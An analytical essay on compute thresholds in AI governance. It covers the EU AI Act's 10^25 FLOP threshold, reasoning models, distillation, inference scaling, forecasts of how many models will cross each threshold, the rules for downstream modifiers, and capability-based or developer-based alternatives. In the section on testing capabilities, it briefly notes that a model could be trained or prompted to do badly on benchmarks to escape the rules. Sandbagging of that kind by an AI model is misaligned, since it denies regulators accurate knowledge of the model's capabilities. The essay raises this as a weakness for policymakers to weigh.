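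*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) used DeepSeek's success to argue against relying mainly on compute. The case does show that a regulator who used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to find the models with the strongest reasoning would have missed R1-Zero. But a score in competition mathematics is not a dangerous capability, and R1-Zero came after o1.

According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an ordinary model would have needed about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on some mathematics and science tests. On those tests, a reasoning model at the European threshold would therefore perform about as well as an ordinary model at the American threshold, which is ten times higher.

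Distillation causes a similar problem. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and took 3% as much compute to train. The EU has decided not to count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller model's total. This is less worrying when the larger model is above the threshold, because its developer should already have tested it for dangerous abilities that the smaller one might pick up. The concern grows if that developer is outside the regulator's reach.

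Heim and Koessler wrote their defence in 2024, shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They knew that techniques applied after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They suggested that regulators judge the finished system when choosing a threshold, and perhaps leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future techniques. But they thought such techniques were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had received orders of magnitude more pre-training, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models.

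This has held up better than their advice to count pre-training alone. A tenfold gain would use up their whole safety margin but not exceed it, and the companies with the largest models can apply the same techniques. Epoch AI still expected frontier capabilities to appear among the models with the most compute, and thought compute could help identify which models deserve scrutiny. The techniques weaken the case for a fixed threshold such as 10^25 more than the case for looking at the largest models first.

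The writer in Transformer proposed also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps for inference. This becomes more useful as developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) estimated that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it could reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, after which its growth would slow to roughly fourfold a year. A model trained that way would again have a large compute total, so a threshold would be unlikely to miss it. The remaining problem is that the total counts every operation as equally valuable.

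Inference compute is harder to include, because people use it after training. The essay *How well does RL scale?* separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer chains of thought in an early reasoning model. Reinforcement learning improved the model's answers even at the same length, but letting it use chains of thought about 30 times longer improved them much more. Users or developers can therefore increase what a model can do without adding to its training compute.

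The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could "derail" governance based on training compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from Anderljung's own organisation, says more mildly that rapid growth in inference could "potentially undermine" such measures. More recently, Caparelli Piochi argued in *The Inference Gap* (2026) that models trained below a threshold can match frontier capability if they get enough inference compute, and so escape the stricter rules.

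Anderljung answered briefly in February 2026, in a discussion on X copied by LunarCrush. He said the compute threshold determines which models are in scope under the AI Act and the Code of Practice. A company then has to update its report on a model if a change seriously weakens its case that the risk was acceptable, and he gave "increasing inference" as an example.

That works for a model above the threshold, because the company has to reconsider the risk whenever the extra inference makes a real difference, so the regulator does not need to convert inference into an equivalent amount of training. It does not help with the models that worry Caparelli Piochi, whose developers have no such report to update. Anderljung has made no known published statement on those models or on distillation.

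The cost of inference limits the danger for now, but this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Someone who relies on long inference has to pay for it with every use, so a copy of the weights is worth less to a criminal with a small budget than it would be if the ability came from training alone. Ord similarly argued that more inference at deployment would make open-weight models less important.

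## Where to set the threshold, and what could replace it

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, while the leading companies keep using more to go beyond it. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold, and one who wants to examine only the leading models has to keep raising it. Anderljung has helped argue for both. His 2023 white paper suggested a threshold that falls over time. In 2025, he and other drafters of the EU's Code of Practice warned that the EU threshold would soon catch too many models.

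### Why one fixed number cannot do both jobs

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears at 10^25 FLOP, at a time when the largest training run has used 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 then catches the models with that ability and also every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Now let methods improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier, and let the largest runs grow fourfold. After two years, the ability takes only

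10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

while the models within a factor of ten of the largest begin at

10^25 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The right thresholds for the two purposes now differ by a factor of about 144. A regulator who keeps the threshold at 10^25 misses some models with the dangerous ability and also covers a growing number that are nowhere near the frontier.

To address the first problem, Anderljung and his co-authors proposed in the white paper a threshold that would "formulaically decay" as new models did better on standard benchmarks. They gave no formula, but a simple version might halve the threshold if a new model needed only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a score that used to take 10^26. Developers would at least know the rule in advance. But someone has to choose the benchmarks, and the compute needed for a good general score may fall faster or slower than the compute needed for a dangerous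 ability.

A falling threshold would also reach small developers fairly quickly. If it fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^23 after five years. The small language model in the Commission's worked example took more compute than that to train. It used 370,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $740,000 at Clark's price of $2 an hour. By then the threshold would have lost one of the advantages the white paper claimed for it, that only developers who could afford to comply would cross it.

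A threshold could reasonably rise even if the goal is to prevent a fixed harm, because, as the white paper noted, society's defences may improve so that an ability stops being dangerous. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission, made a similar point about society adapting and recommended regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. Such reviews seem more sensible than a formula, since no benchmark measures how well society can defend itself.

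EU law leans towards raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that only equals the best models of 2023 no longer meets that definition, however many operations went into training it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The law firm Pinsent Masons saw a case for either raising or lowering it. A higher number would fit the EU's efforts to reduce regulatory burdens, while a lower one would account for how much developers could do with less compute, as DeepSeek had shown. Either change would be reasonable as policy.

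### How many models will cross each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar did the work as a fellow at GovAI, where Manning is a researcher, and they thanked Anderljung for feedback.

They started from the total compute available for AI and worked down to individual models:

- They took two estimates of how fast the total is growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight. The result is about 4.1-fold.
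- They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
- They let the largest training run take somewhere between 5% and 50% of the compute used for training in its year.
- They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

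They then drew models at random from each size range until they had used up the compute, and counted how many exceeded each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the runs.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
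|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column counts only new models, while the other two are running totals, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Going by the medians, about 142 models would cross 10^25 from 2025 to 2028, compared with about 60 that would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Even so, the number of new models above 10^25 grows every year, while the number near the frontier stays about the same.

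Epoch AI's counts through April 2025 are consistent with the forecast. Epoch found 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, compared with 23 by Kumar and Manning's method. By April 2025 it had found about 30, including two above 10^26. Six of these had come out in the previous two months. At that rate there would have been about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast but within the range.

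Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This was a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023, and only four models above 10^25 existed by the end of 2023. The forecast for 2028 depends much more on how companies divide their compute between training and everything else, which nobody outside the companies knows well.

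The number of regulated models may also differ from these forecasts. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the forecast is probably too low for models far below the frontier. But some of the models will never be on sale in the EU, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models.

Kumar and Manning sketched a threshold set relative to the frontier. At the start of each quarter, a regulator would look up the largest model to date. Any model trained during the next three months would be in scope if it used at least a tenth as much training compute. This keeps the regulator's workload steady, but developers can no longer be sure years ahead which rules will apply, and a training run that lasts longer than a quarter could start under one threshold and finish under another. One unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone. If a company trained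 a model with ten times more compute than any before it, most of its competitors' new models would drop out of scope without being any safer.

### What the code's drafters asked for

When the Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its safety and security chapter issued a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They signed it as a group, without listing names. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) identifies the chairs as Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, who worked with six vice-chairs. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on companies' internal risk management, one of the three groups behind the chapter, so the signature covers him, but it does not show which parts he wrote or cared about most.

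The drafters had assumed that the duties for models with systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They thought 10^25 might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but that it "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models", since estimates suggested there would be hundreds of models above it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use the tools it had:

- update the threshold;
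- give companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk;
- explore thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities;
- announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

The statement includes neither a new threshold nor an explicit call for a higher one, though its complaint about catching too many models is hardly an argument for a lower one. The range of 5 to 15 companies is also consistent with Kumar and Manning's figure of about 15 new models a year near the frontier, especially since one company often releases several.

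Most of this follows from what Anderljung and his co-authors wrote in 2023. They expected the rules to apply to a handful of companies, and wanted regulators to refine the scope using features other than compute. The request about enforcement goes further. If the Commission enforced the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might no longer be subject to them once better models existed, even though the weapon would be just as deadly. The white paper's falling threshold was meant to cover such models.

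The statement doesn't mean that Anderljung has given up on the older idea. The drafters were interpreting a law that already defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models, and he had told 80,000 Hours that society would need other defences against the models that follow. But it does show which problem he and his colleagues considered more urgent in Europe. He is not known to have proposed a replacement for the 10^25 threshold.

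The Commission has acted on only part of this. Its July 2025 guidelines let companies contest the presumption with evidence about a model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But a company's duties continue during the challenge, so this is not yet the quick route the drafters had in mind.

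France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026 it made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised an MLex report on an internal note. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing the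 threshold, so the Commission began enforcement in August with the original one. No later decision to change it is known.

### When someone else continues the training

A developer can publish the weights of a model below the threshold, and another company can then train it further until the total compute is above it. In 2023, Anderljung and his co-authors suggested some minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, that means models from 10^25 or even 10^24 upwards. The original developer, which is the last party able to act before copies spread, would have to meet these requirements.

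Anderljung returned to the question with Sophie Williams and Jonas Schuett in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). Companies that modify models are numerous and varied, so regulating all of them directly could be impractical and hold back innovation. Anderljung and his co-authors expected that governments would need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification. They thought direct duties for modifiers might also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

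The Commission's guidelines use relative compute to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on duties of its own. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This spares the many businesses that only lightly adapt a model for their customers. A company that knows the original model's compute can also work out before it starts whether it will exceed the limit.

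The rule gives odd results for large models. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore train the model further with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider, even though that exceeds the entire threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's reasoning model is a more worrying example. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its mathematics using only about 20% of the original compute, so another company could have done that training and stayed below a third. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute than that.

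The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has published an alternative framework for treating a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. That would be a better test of the DeepSeek case, but it can be applied only after the modification has been made.

### Testing capabilities instead

The Joint Research Centre also commissioned a report, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, on a method for identifying high-impact capabilities directly. The method starts with models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical technique, can condense the scores into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. A regulator can then use those numbers to compare a new model with the leading ones.

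This matches the legal definition much better than counting operations does. It would cover a model like R1-Zero, which the EU threshold misses, and exempt a large but mediocre one. Running ordinary benchmarks also costs much less than a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a study of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, so even fairly small developers could probably do it.

But the scale measures general ability, so regulators would still have to find out whether a capable model is dangerous. Companies that wanted to avoid the rules could also train or prompt a model to do badly on the benchmarks. And Anderljung wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply, but no capability test can be run that early.

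The code he helped draft already contains a rule of this type. It exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition), presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The capability comparison works well here because it comes after a compute threshold has already brought the developer into scope.

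A government can also test for one specific danger. President Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release testing reportedly relies on classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to tailor their models to the tests. But if the reports are right, a company can't check its own model in advance, and it has even less information before training. A cyber benchmark would also miss a model whose main danger is biological.

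### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based regulation would apply to companies based on features such as how much they spend on AI research and development, which a company knows from its budget before it trains anything. Nobody has to decide whether synthetic data or distillation counts toward a model's compute total. A company also cannot avoid the rules by moving its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference, because it has to pay for all of them. The rules can also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as security against theft and the company's internal use of unreleased systems.

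Anderljung's proposal included some of this from the start. He favoured a licence to be a frontier developer as well as a licence for each release, and the first of these regulates the company. His approach still needed a way to decide which companies were frontier developers, and in 2023 he based that decision on their models.

A spending test would burden large companies and spare start-ups and universities, but it could cover a big company that spends heavily on research into recommendation systems and never trains a frontier model, and miss a small one that takes open weights, improves them cheaply and ends up with something dangerous. Ball's newer proposal therefore has the same gap he criticised in a rising compute threshold. Its advantage is that it covers more of what large companies do.

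Specialised biological models are a problem for both approaches, because they need relatively little compute and can come from small organisations. In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a report on AI regulation in Britain, Anderljung and his colleagues Oliver Ritchie and Tom Rachman proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development, and separate defences against the risks from biological design tools.

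Most duties in California's SB 53 depend on both training compute and revenue. Requiring both protects small developers as the compute threshold gets cheaper to cross every year. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue can train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the duties. A law that applied to companies meeting either condition would close that gap, but it would also cover large businesses that don't develop frontier models.
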